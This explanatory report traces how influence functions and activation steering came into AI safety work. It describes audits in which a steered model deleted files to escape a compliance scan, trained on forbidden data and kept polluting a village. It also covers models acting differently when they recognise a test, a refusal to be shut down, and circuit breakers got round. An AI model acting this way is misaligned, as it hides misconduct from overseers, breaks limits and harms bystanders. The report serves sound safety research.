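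*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of real retraining on a range of networks. It measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means that both methods put the examples in the same order. For a tiny network that classified iris flowers, the correlation was 0.97 when training included a penalty on large weights and 0.51 when it did not. Widening a network from 8 units per layer to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also had lower correlations. On ImageNet the retraining results were themselves noisy, so they were not a reliable standard for judging the estimates.

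*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. The three largest have separate causes. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum of the loss. Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the old ones. If the original training stopped early, training for longer changes the model for reasons unrelated to the missing example. The other two parts are errors from mathematical approximations, and they were at least ten times smaller in most networks.

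Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question, which they named the proximal Bregman response function. It describes the model that would

minimise over θ: average change in outputs + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here θₛ is the trained model's weights, ε is the extra weight on example z (negative for removal) and λ is the damping. The first term, a Bregman divergence, keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to what they were, and the last term keeps its weights close to θₛ. In effect, the formula estimates a small local adjustment to a finished model.

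Influence functions are good enough for finding mislabelled examples, as Bae and colleagues point out. But a developer who plans to delete data and retrain wants to know how the model would change without that data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the version by Bae and colleagues as a remedy.

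### How EK-FAC reached language models

Even the approximate method was too slow for language models, because it could take thousands of steps to answer each question. By 2022 the largest model anyone had studied this way had 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) reached 52 billion with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which other researchers had developed mainly to speed up training.

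EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of H would have a trillion entries. But the gradient for each weight is just the layer's input at one end of the connection times the error signal at the other. If inputs and error signals vary independently, two much smaller tables are enough:

H ≈ A ⊗ S

A is a table of how the inputs vary together, S is the equivalent table for the error signals, and ⊗ means multiplying every entry of A by every entry of S. Each table has a million entries. The inverse of the product is the product of the inverses, so the computer can invert A and S separately. This takes about two billion operations, compared with about a billion billion to invert the full product directly.

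Inputs and error signals are not independent, and the eigenvalue correction removes part of the error caused by assuming they are. The program uses A and S only to find a million directions in which the weights can move, then measures the curvature along each direction from real data. To apply the inverse, it splits a gradient into these directions, divides each part by its curvature plus the damping, and recombines the parts. Fitting the tables takes a lot of computation, but a researcher does it once per model and can then use them to answer many questions.

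Scoring a training passage also requires computing its gradient, and doing this for the whole training set would take as much computation as training the model. Grosse and colleagues compressed the gradients for dozens of questions so that they all fit in memory, then scored each passage against all of them in one pass. They scanned at least ten million passages, which was only a fraction of the data.

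### What Grosse and colleagues found

In one test, Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared phrases with the refusal, such as "continue existing", and one was about the politics of the Israeli parliament. In a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage was from a science-fiction story in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. The researchers took such results as evidence that models role-play in this way by imitating similar behaviour in the training data, rather than through sophisticated planning.

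This evidence is useful for safety research because a model that imitates a story calls for a different response from one that is scheming to survive. But it is indirect, because the refusal came from a model that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller dataset to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The analysis covered smaller models before fine-tuning.

Oddly, a passage had a noticeable influence only if words related to the question came before words related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the influence fell almost to zero.

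The most important result for anyone hoping to delete harmful data was that the model's ordinary behaviour seemed to come from a great many passages that each contributed a little, so deleting the hundred most influential might change almost nothing. An influence score of 1 would mean that one more copy of a passage multiplies the probability of the model's whole answer by about 2.7. In the eight cases that Grosse and colleagues plotted, no passage scored that high, and few scored above 0.1, which corresponds to an increase of about 10%.

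### Filtering planted data

Fine-tuning data is easier to search because the datasets are far smaller. Even a few bad examples in them can do real damage. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) hid 97 harmful conversations from the ToxicChat collection among about 41,700 others, and ran a similar test with 65 from XSTest-Response. Their method leaves out the inverse Hessian and measures whether a training example's gradient points the same way as the gradients of known harmful examples. A classifier flagged fewer than 200 candidates for these known examples, and people then checked them.

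They removed the 100 highest-scoring examples, retrained two models and counted how often each gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. The table compares the results with those from filtering with the best rival detector.

| Model and test | No filtering | Best rival detector | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ToxicChat | 93.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, XSTest-Response | 50% | 15% | 5% |
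| Gemma 2 9B, ToxicChat | 90.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, XSTest-Response | 100% | 20% | 15% |

Gradient similarity did best in all four comparisons, but only by one, two, four and one requests, in tests of 30 and 20 requests. The WildGuard classifier was better at finding the planted XSTest examples, although removing the examples it picked helped less. In a separate test on gender bias, which ordinary safety classifiers don't cover, filtering reduced one model's bias score only from 0.16 to 0.14, compared with 0.04 for the same model trained on unbiased data.

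A deeper problem is that influence functions usually start from one particular answer, and the most influential examples may share its words rather than its fault. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the answer with a concept. They took a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil", much like the weights of a probe, and asked which training examples would increase activity along it:

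influence on the concept = ∇f_v(x_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here f_v is the activity along direction v for a test input. When a model gave violent advice about revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The concept version pointed to data about criminality and conspiracy theories.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Each training set was half harmful examples and half ordinary ones. Removing the most influential examples and retraining made the models substantially less "evil", and the concept version worked better than standard influence functions on all four datasets.

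They also simplified the formula step by step. Leaving out the Hessian and the other terms that are slow to compute eventually gives v · a, the direction multiplied by the example's activations, which is a linear probe. The probe processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. The probe did well when the harmful data resembled the behaviour under test, but sometimes failed completely when the data consisted of wrong answers to maths problems. Influence functions were more reliable on the maths data.

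The probe gave the best result on a real collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2–3% of which were toxic. A model trained on the safest 5% of the data followed instructions as well as one trained on all of it, and its "evil" score was 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on everything.

### When the harmful data is not a separate batch

In 2026 Rosser and Lee published a less encouraging comparison on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. In their first test, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used each method to select half of the 12,000 for removal, then retrained the model on the rest.

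| Method of choosing what to remove | Share of removed examples that were risky | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0% |

EK-FAC did little better than random removal. Each percentage is based on at most 800 answers, so sampling error alone would often produce a gap about as large as the 1.8 points between the two methods. Removing too few risky examples alone does not explain the result, since comparing activations removed fewer and left half as many misaligned answers.

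The judge's perfect score also calls for caution, because risky financial advice is easy for a language model to recognise. Anyone who can spot the harmful examples by reading them doesn't need influence functions. Attribution would be most valuable for harmful data that looks harmless, and this test deliberately included none. Kowal and colleagues had better results with influence functions in a similar setting, but the two studies used different harmful data and different measures of misalignment, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

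Rosser and Lee then tested seven behaviours that nobody had planted, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on about 25,000 examples from its own published fine-tuning data. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest, then retrained the model. For most of the behaviours, no method did better than removing examples at random.

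Removing 10% of the data did not make the "feelings" habit any less common, even though only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Rosser and Lee also tried changing the data instead of deleting it, but after they stripped all the bold markers from the training examples, the model used bold just as often.

A model trained only on coding problems also showed many of the habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned them earlier in training, as part of a general assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning makes it show that character. If so, no small set of examples was responsible for the habits, and even a perfect attribution method would have failed to find one. Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Training on code alone did not produce it, removing the examples chosen by the probe or the judge reduced it, and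 adding such examples to the coding data restored it.

Rosser and Lee ran a small experiment, using 1% of the fine-tuning data and training a limited set of added weights instead of the whole model. Their model gave a usable assistant-style answer 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published version. The results therefore can't show whether filtering would work on a full-sized system, or on data from every stage of training. They do show that a method can pass a test with planted data and still fail on behaviors the model learned in ordinary training. They are also consistent with Grosse and colleagues' earlier finding that influence is spread over many passages.

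Influence functions are no longer clearly cheaper or more expensive than the alternatives. EK-FAC took about two hours on eight high-end processors. The language-model judge cost more than that when it scored several behaviours, and the probe was much cheaper than either. Retraining took most of the time and money, and it is needed with any of these methods to confirm that deleting the data worked.

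### The five dates

EK-FAC made influence functions workable on large language models in 2023, but it is debatable whether they have passed a controlled safety test. The strongest evidence that they have is a study by Kowal and colleagues, in which influence functions reduced planted misalignment and beat a probe on some of the harder data. However, probes matched or beat influence functions elsewhere, and Rosser and Lee found almost no benefit over chance. Counting the work of Pan and colleagues would make the date a year earlier, but their method lacks the inverse Hessian that influence functions normally use.

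The use of influence functions on a real system is harder to date. Grosse and colleagues did their work with Anthropic, but on research models distinct from those behind Claude. A company could also filter its training data with influence functions without announcing it, so the last two milestones have no dates here, though they may have been reached.

| Milestone | Date | Event | Lag from 1974 | Lag from March 2017 |
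|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 1974, or March 2017 for deep networks | Hampel's paper; Koh and Liang apply the idea to neural networks | – | – |
| Working method | August 2023 | Grosse and colleagues use EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters | 49 years | 6 years 5 months |
| Useful in a controlled test | February 2026, disputed | Kowal and colleagues reduce planted misalignment; Rosser and Lee find little benefit | 52 years | 8 years 11 months |
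| Used on a real system | Undated | The 2023 study used research models, not Claude | Unknown | Unknown |
| Routine use | Undated | – | Unknown | Unknown |

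## How did activation steering come into safety audits?

Activation steering is quick to try because it changes a model's activations while the model runs and needs no retraining. Confirming that influence functions have found harmful training data, by contrast, requires retraining the model. Anthropic used activation steering to audit a commercial model about two years after Turner and colleagues published their paper on the method. The auditors wanted to know how the model would behave without its internal representation of a suspected test, so they subtracted that representation from its activations and ran the test again.

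### From word arithmetic to steering vectors

Researchers were adding and subtracting the numbers that models use to represent concepts long before they steered chatbots. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues trained a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, and found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Two years later Radford, Metz and Chintala took the numbers that made an image generator produce smiling women, subtracted those for women with neutral faces, added those for men with neutral faces, and got smiling men. Using single pictures gave unstable results, so they averaged the numbers for three of each kind.

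Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) applied the idea to GPT-2, a model that writes text, in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They used gradients to search for a vector that would make GPT-2 write a chosen sentence, without changing the model's weights. This worked for nearly every sentence they tried, but each one needed its own search. Arithmetic on the vectors could also turn a negative review into a positive one.

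In 2023, Turner and colleagues removed the search by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another. Three other groups published related methods the same year. Li, Patel and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used probes to find the parts of a model that best separated true answers from false ones, and steered only those. This raised one model's score on a truthfulness test from 32.5% to 65.1%. Zou, Phan and colleagues showed in *Representation Engineering* that broad concepts can be steered too. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) gives honesty as the example. In December, Rimsky and colleagues averaged the differences over many pairs of examples instead of using one pair. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), this gives more robust vectors.

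### The recipe in two dimensions

The usual recipe starts with two sets of prompts that differ in one concept, such as being tested. The researcher averages the activations on each set, subtracts one average from the other, and adds a multiple of the result to the activations while the model works on something else:

v = average on set A − average on set B

h′ = h + γv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer for one token, and γ is the strength. A positive γ promotes the concept and a negative one suppresses it.

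Suppose a layer has two activations instead of several thousand. Two prompts that describe a test produce (5, 2) and (3, 4), and two that describe an ordinary conversation produce (2, 1) and (0, 3). The averages are (4, 3) and (1, 2), so v, the difference between them, is (3, 1). Multiplying each of a prompt's activations by the matching number in v and adding the products gives a score for how test-like the prompt is. The average test prompt scores 15 and the average conversation scores 5. An auditor gives the model a new scenario, which produces (5, 4) and scores 19.

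| Strength γ | Activations after steering | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 4) | 19 |
| −0.5 | (3.5, 3.5) | 14 |
| −1 | (2, 3) | 9 |
| −5 | (−10, −1) | −31 |

At a strength of −1, the scenario resembles a conversation more than a test. At −5 the activations are unlike anything the model normally produces, and its output will probably be nonsense. No strength, layer or token position is right for every case, as *FleetPilot* (2026) points out, so researchers have to experiment.

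The score is a simple probe, made by the same kind of subtraction as Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes.

Steering at −1 also lowered the second activation from 4 to 3. If that activation tracks how cautious the model is, the model has become less cautious as well as less suspicious. An auditor who sees it misbehave can't tell which change caused it.

### Prompting usually worked better

A developer who wants a model to mention bridges in every answer can simply ask it to. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared asking with steering in AxBench, a test of 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated zero on any of them scored zero overall.

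Prompting averaged about 0.9, while steering with a difference of averages scored about 0.2. Steering with directions from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many directions that each tend to stand for one recognisable concept, scored even lower. Yet the difference of averages was among the best methods for detecting a concept, so it did find the right direction, but steering the model along that direction often made the answer worse.

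Part of the gap may exist because ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, whereas a prompt can affect each token differently. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a way to measure how a successful prompt changes the activations and train a model to imitate those changes. Other researchers found that the same vector can work well on some inputs and push others the wrong way. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) treats sensitivity to steering strength as a critical drawback and cites several studies in which steering for safety made models refuse harmless requests.

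AxBench measured how well methods could make a model express a chosen concept, which is easy to do with a prompt. An auditor instead needs to remove a model's suspicion that its situation isn't real, and a prompt is poorly suited to that. A message insisting that a strange situation is real would make many people more suspicious, and it might do the same to a model.

Two offshoots of activation steering use activations during training, where developers can check for damage before release. Zou and colleagues introduced one of them, circuit breakers, in 2024. They fine-tuned models until the activations for harmful answers pointed in a direction unrelated to their original one, while the activations for harmless conversations stayed about the same. If the model then starts a harmful answer, the text tends to break down into gibberish. People later got past this defence fairly often by spreading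 an attack over several messages.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A researcher supplies the name and description of a trait, such as "evil" or a tendency to flatter, and a language model writes the contrasting prompts. Chen and colleagues also added the vector for a bad trait while fine-tuning models on flawed data, and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, fine-tuning shifted the weights less toward it.

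### Why the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had lost their value

In September 2025, as Anthropic prepared to release Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model repeatedly said that it was being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), its report on tests of the new model, states that Sonnet 4.5 refused or voiced this suspicion in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. It also reports that the AI Security Institute found that an early version mentioned being in an evaluation, without prompting, 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research could not rule out that the model so rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests partly because it recognized that it was being tested.

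One set of tests consisted of 100 "honeypots", invented situations designed to elicit misbehaviour. In a typical one, the model works for a company and finds emails showing that it can delete evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in any of them, but more than 80% of the time its responses included a statement that it was probably being tested. An auditor can't infer much about how a model behaves elsewhere from a perfect score on tests that it recognises.

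Anthropic's researchers suspected that the model might also recognise tests without mentioning it. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one, and looked for the directions whose activity had grown most. On the tests for misbehaviour, several of the top ten concerned fake or fictional content. The researchers selected ten such directions and made four more vectors by subtraction, for example by contrasting "The following is a fictional scenario" with the same sentence about a real scenario.

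The researchers then subtracted one vector at a time from the activations at every token and repeated the tests. They chose the steering strength by trial and error and discarded incoherent transcripts.

| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Misaligned, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
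| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

All fourteen vectors made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots. Only some made it misbehave, and most of those raised the misbehavior rate to between 1% and 5%. The 8–9% figure is the highest of the fourteen results, so it overstates the typical effect.

Steering in any direction might damage a model enough to make it misbehave. To check this, the researchers steered with ten random directions from the same autoencoder, at the same strength. These reduced talk of testing by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions. Ten directions on 100 prompts would give about a thousand responses, so random damage is unlikely to explain the honeypot results.

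In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 had been sharing its employer's proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan was due, but a maintenance window would let the model delete the files without leaving a record. Without steering, it refused to delete anything and promised to be open about what had happened. When the researchers subtracted a vector contrasting "undergoing testing" with "having a conversation", the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. The unsteered response had not mentioned a test, which suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had affected the model's behavior.

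### Why this did not reveal a hidden, worse model

The steered Sonnet 4.5 deleted the files, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that the model's good behaviour without steering was an act. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved no more than an unsteered Sonnet 4, which was already a public product. In the financial-crime tests, steering produced no misbehaviour.

Anthropic also steered the model during 50 longer conversations with its automated auditor. In one, the model trained a program on user data marked "DO NOT USE" while acknowledging that this broke the rules. In another, it managed a mine and kept production going after learning that the runoff was poisoning villagers. In both cases it went along with the pressure in the scenario. The researchers did not see it pursue goals of its own, as a model with a hidden agenda might. They noted that recognising a test might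 simply remind a model of its ethical principles.

Steering may also have changed more than the model's suspicion that it was being tested. In the file-deletion case, the model did not reason aloud about whether to delete the files, which was unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios. Anthropic considered whether steering had degraded the model's reasoning. It also could not rule out that some of the vectors mixed evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, as in the two-dimensional example. This is less likely because none of the prompts used to make the vectors mentioned good or bad conduct.

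In a separate check without steering, the researchers examined 1,000 ordinary responses from an earlier version of the model to see whether four of the directions were less active when it misbehaved. They were only slightly less active, so these directions explain little of why the model behaved well in some runs and badly in others. The earlier version also misbehaved more than the final one under steering, so some of the improvement during training must have come from something other than getting better at recognizing tests.

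The audit showed that the result of zero out of 100 was too favorable to rely on. It couldn't establish the true rate, because nobody knew how Sonnet 4.5 would act in a similar situation that it fully believed was real.

### A test with a known answer

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) dealt with that problem by building a model whose behaviour they knew in both settings. They chose a harmless habit, writing type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data each part handles. They trained a model on documents stating that it used type hints during evaluations but not in deployment, and that a certain cue always meant an evaluation. Then they trained it to use type hints in evaluation settings. The resulting model wrote more type hints when it appeared to be under evaluation.

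Steering suppressed the difference, so the model wrote code during an evaluation as it would in deployment. The steering vector came from the model as it was before any of this training. An auditor could likewise take a vector from an early version of a model, made before it learned to act differently under test. But a coding habit is very different from deception, and a model that learns to recognize tests by itself may represent them differently from one that researchers trained to recognize them.

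### The later audits

Anthropic repeated the procedure in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing evaluation awareness made the model somewhat more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from a developer, with little effect on other behaviour. Anthropic offered a possible innocent explanation, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and it might do so with real users as well. Mowshowitz thought this should not be hard to test. By his account, Anthropic also found that steering reduced what the model said about being tested more than its unspoken awareness. If so, the audit only partly did what it was meant to do. METR (2026), an independent evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the model, recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

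Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a small group of partners in April, reports signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions inside the company. Most of the audit turns with these signs contained no mention of being evaluated. The researchers used three vectors for evaluation awareness and a better kind of control, made from pairs of neutral sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Subtracting the awareness vectors from an early version of the model moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the steered model still behaved better than an unsteered Opus 4.6.

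Anthropic also steered Mythos Preview with other concepts to study why it sometimes took destructive actions while working on a task. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the system card, vectors for peaceful and relaxed moods made these actions more common because the model deliberated less. Vectors for frustration and a perfectionist character made them less common.

The audit of Claude Mythos 5 in June gave weaker results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes 200 scenarios, chosen because they often led the model to mention being tested. Only one of three vectors clearly both reduced those mentions and increased misbehaviour. Neutral vectors, like the train-station one, had effects on misbehaviour "of comparable or smaller magnitude", so part of the increase may have been unrelated to evaluation awareness.

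Aranguri and Bloom had meanwhile found that the vector contrasting a test with a conversation may also make a model friendlier and more conversational, and Anthropic saw the same in its own experiments. The deleted-files example in the Sonnet 4.5 audit used this vector. The example now looks less convincing than it did in 2025, because a friendlier model may also be more compliant. The random-direction controls used for Sonnet 4.5 could not have detected this, since they tested only whether arbitrary disruption to the model would have the same effect.

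### Why evaluation awareness still matters

The AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The institute's figure for Sonnet 4.5 fifteen months earlier was 16.6%, though the two tests may not have measured quite the same thing.

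Auditors can set aside the conversations in which a model suspects a test if these are one in six, but if they are 96%, too few remain to study. Anthropic already had this problem in 2025, when the final Sonnet 4.5 produced too few unsuspecting responses for one of the company's analyses. More realistic tests would help, but some of the situations auditors most want to examine, such as a chance for the model to steal its own weights, will look suspicious however carefully auditors write them. Even an imperfect way to reduce the model's suspicion is therefore useful.

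Activation steering will work less well in audits if models learn to notice it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can notice steering in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He told models that he might add a concept to their activations and asked whether they detected one. At the best strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported a concept when he had added none.

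Nobody asks the model to look for steering in an audit, so it would probably notice less often than when asked. The steering vector may also suppress the thought that something artificial is going on. But a model that did notice would have a strong hint that it was being tested, and newer models may be better at noticing. Auditors can check the transcripts for remarks about strange or intrusive thoughts, although a model can notice something without mentioning it.

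### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic demonstrated steering openly in May 2024 by letting the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet whose activations it had changed so that the model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Two years later, the company listed steering among the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic openly sent requests about cyberattacks or biological weapons to a less powerful model. But its safeguard for people trying to build leading AI systems of their own would "not be visible to the user", according to the original system card, as quoted by Ready (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable would keep answering these users, but less effectively, through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the last of which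 means training a small set of extra weights.

Anthropic expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026), but researchers were still furious. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Nathan Lambert called it "appalling". Ready, a software developer, said that after a bad answer, a user could not tell whether the model was confused, the task was impossible or a hidden rule had taken effect.

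Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours, as Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told *Wired*, as quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). The system card's changelog for 11 June shows that the company dropped the hidden modification but kept the restriction, a smaller change than some of its critics wanted. When a classifier detects work on a leading AI system, Anthropic's apps now switch to a Claude Opus model and tell the user, while programs that connect to Fable directly get a refusal with a reason.

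The revised card confirms that Anthropic launched the first version and that it involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Steering was one of three methods on the original list, so Anthropic may not have steered any Fable user's conversation. The card also says that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which fits the evidence from AxBench that it is hard to steer a model without making it perform worse.

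The secrecy caused most of the anger, and secretly rewriting people's prompts would probably have caused as much. Steering in an audit avoids this problem because customers never use the steered copy. A small drop in that copy's performance also matters little, provided the controls can separate the drop from the effect under study.

### The five dates

Activation steering was used in a real audit before anyone had published a test of that use in which the answer was known. Turner and colleagues' toxicity result could count as an earlier controlled test, but AxBench later found that prompting was much better for steering models in general. The table therefore uses the study by Hua and colleagues, which had appeared by the ICLR conference in April 2026.

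The table's evidence for routine use is the Mythos Preview system card, in which Anthropic describes its audit as following "the same general methodology" as earlier ones. This evidence covers only one company and comes from that company. The table omits the Fable episode because the use of steering is unconfirmed and Anthropic replaced the safeguard after two days. It also omits Golden Gate Claude because it had no safety purpose.

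| Milestone | Date | Event | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | August 2023 | Turner and colleagues steer language models by subtracting one prompt's activations from another's | – |
| Working method | December 2023 | Rimsky and colleagues average over many pairs and steer a widely used chatbot model | 4 months |
| Useful in a controlled test | By April 2026 | Hua and colleagues make a test-aware model behave as it does in deployment | At most 2 years 8 months |
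| Used on a real system | September 2025 | Anthropic audits Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 years 1 month |
| Routine use | April 2026 | Anthropic repeats the audit for Claude Mythos Preview, after Opus 4.6 | 2 years 8 months |

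## Why did some findings reach use sooner than others?

Anthropic used activation steering to audit a model about two years after the first report of the method. Probes took more than nine years to reach Gemini. The table gives the dates for all five findings, with the lag from the first report in brackets (y for years, m for months).

| Finding | First report | Working method | Useful in a controlled test | Used on a real system | Routine use | Kind of use | Unfinished? |
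|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Dec 2013 | Dec 2014 (1 y) | Feb 2018 (4 y 2 m) | May 2025 (11 y 5 m) | Jan 2026 (12 y 1 m) | Protecting a running system | No |
| Saliency maps | Dec 2013 | Dec 2013 (0) | Not clearly reached (at least 13 y) | By Oct 2022, for diagnosis (at most 8 y 10 m) | Not reached as a safety check (at least 13 y) | Research, aid to doctors | Yes |
| Probes | Oct 2016 | Oct 2016 (0) | 2024 (about 8 y) | Jan 2026 (9 y 3 m) | Aug 2026 (9 y 10 m) | Protecting a running system | No |
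| Influence functions | Mar 2017 | Aug 2023 (6 y 5 m) | Feb 2026, disputed (8 y 11 m) | Unknown | Unknown | Research | Yes, as far as is public |
| Activation steering | Aug 2023 | Dec 2023 (4 m) | By Apr 2026 (at most 2 y 8 m) | Sept 2025 (2 y 1 m) | Apr 2026 (2 y 8 m) | Audits before release | No |

The dates for routine use are the least certain. Steering may have become routine a few months earlier, since Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 already has a section on inhibiting the model's representations of evaluation awareness. The date for probes applies to only one company. In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues wrote that probes were still not widely adopted because of their limited accuracy, their difficulty locating the harmful part of a conversation, and the overhead of running them.

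### Three first uses within eight months

The first reports of adversarial examples, probes and steering span almost ten years, but companies first used each of them between May 2025 and January 2026. The lags differ mostly because the findings were reported at different times. Something around 2025 seems to have made all three worth using.

The most likely cause is that models began to show the problems these tools address. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Kramár and colleagues quote the company as saying it could no longer rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. A few months later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised so many of its tests that the results meant little.

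Research by the companies fits this account. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found none on keeping a model from doing harm even if it has goals its developer did not intend. Two years later, OpenAI required monitoring for this purpose for its own agents. The count excludes unpublished work, so the companies may have started earlier.

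The same count includes 19 papers on interpretability and 10 on robustness, so the companies had people working on both subjects well before they used the tools. A shortage of safety researchers may not explain why the companies didn't use them until 2025.

A tool may have to address a real problem to reach use, but that doesn't fully explain why some findings got there sooner. Image classifiers already relied on shortcuts in 2013, and saliency maps still haven't become a dependable way to find them. Harmful and mislabelled training data also existed long before influence functions could handle large models.

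### Other explanations

The next table compares the five findings on six possible causes. Several entries are judgement calls.

| | Adversarial examples | Saliency maps | Probes | Influence functions | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did models show the problem at the first report? | Rarely outside research | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Is it cheap to run? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is success easy to measure? | Yes, for images | No | Yes, for misuse | Only by retraining | No |
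| Did a simpler method do the job? | Yes, before chatbots | Often, testing on new data | Yes, at a higher cost | Often | Not in audits |
| Did the inventors work where such systems were built? | Some did | No | No | No | No |
| How hard was the problem? | Very hard until narrowed | Very hard | Moderate for misuse | Very hard | Hard, but rough answers help |
| Time to first safety use | 11 y 5 m | None yet | 9 y 3 m | Unknown | 2 y 1 m |

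Compute requirements do not explain much of the difference in timing. Saliency maps and probes needed little compute from the start, and Anthropic deployed its first classifiers even though they needed a lot of compute to run.

Computation did matter once companies were checking conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the first system's overhead and false refusals limited its use. It also reports that passing only suspicious conversations to the larger classifier, together with newer models and better software, later cut computation by a factor of 5.4. Adding probes cut it by a further factor of about eight, for a 40-fold reduction overall. Probes therefore became attractive soon after companies began running classifiers that needed a lot of computation.

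Another common explanation is a lack of clear measures of success. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) argues that new methods in most of machine learning must show a gain on benchmarks, while interpretability has no agreed standard. It cites work on robots, where success is easier to observe. Researchers used influence functions to remove unhelpful demonstrations from the training data and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

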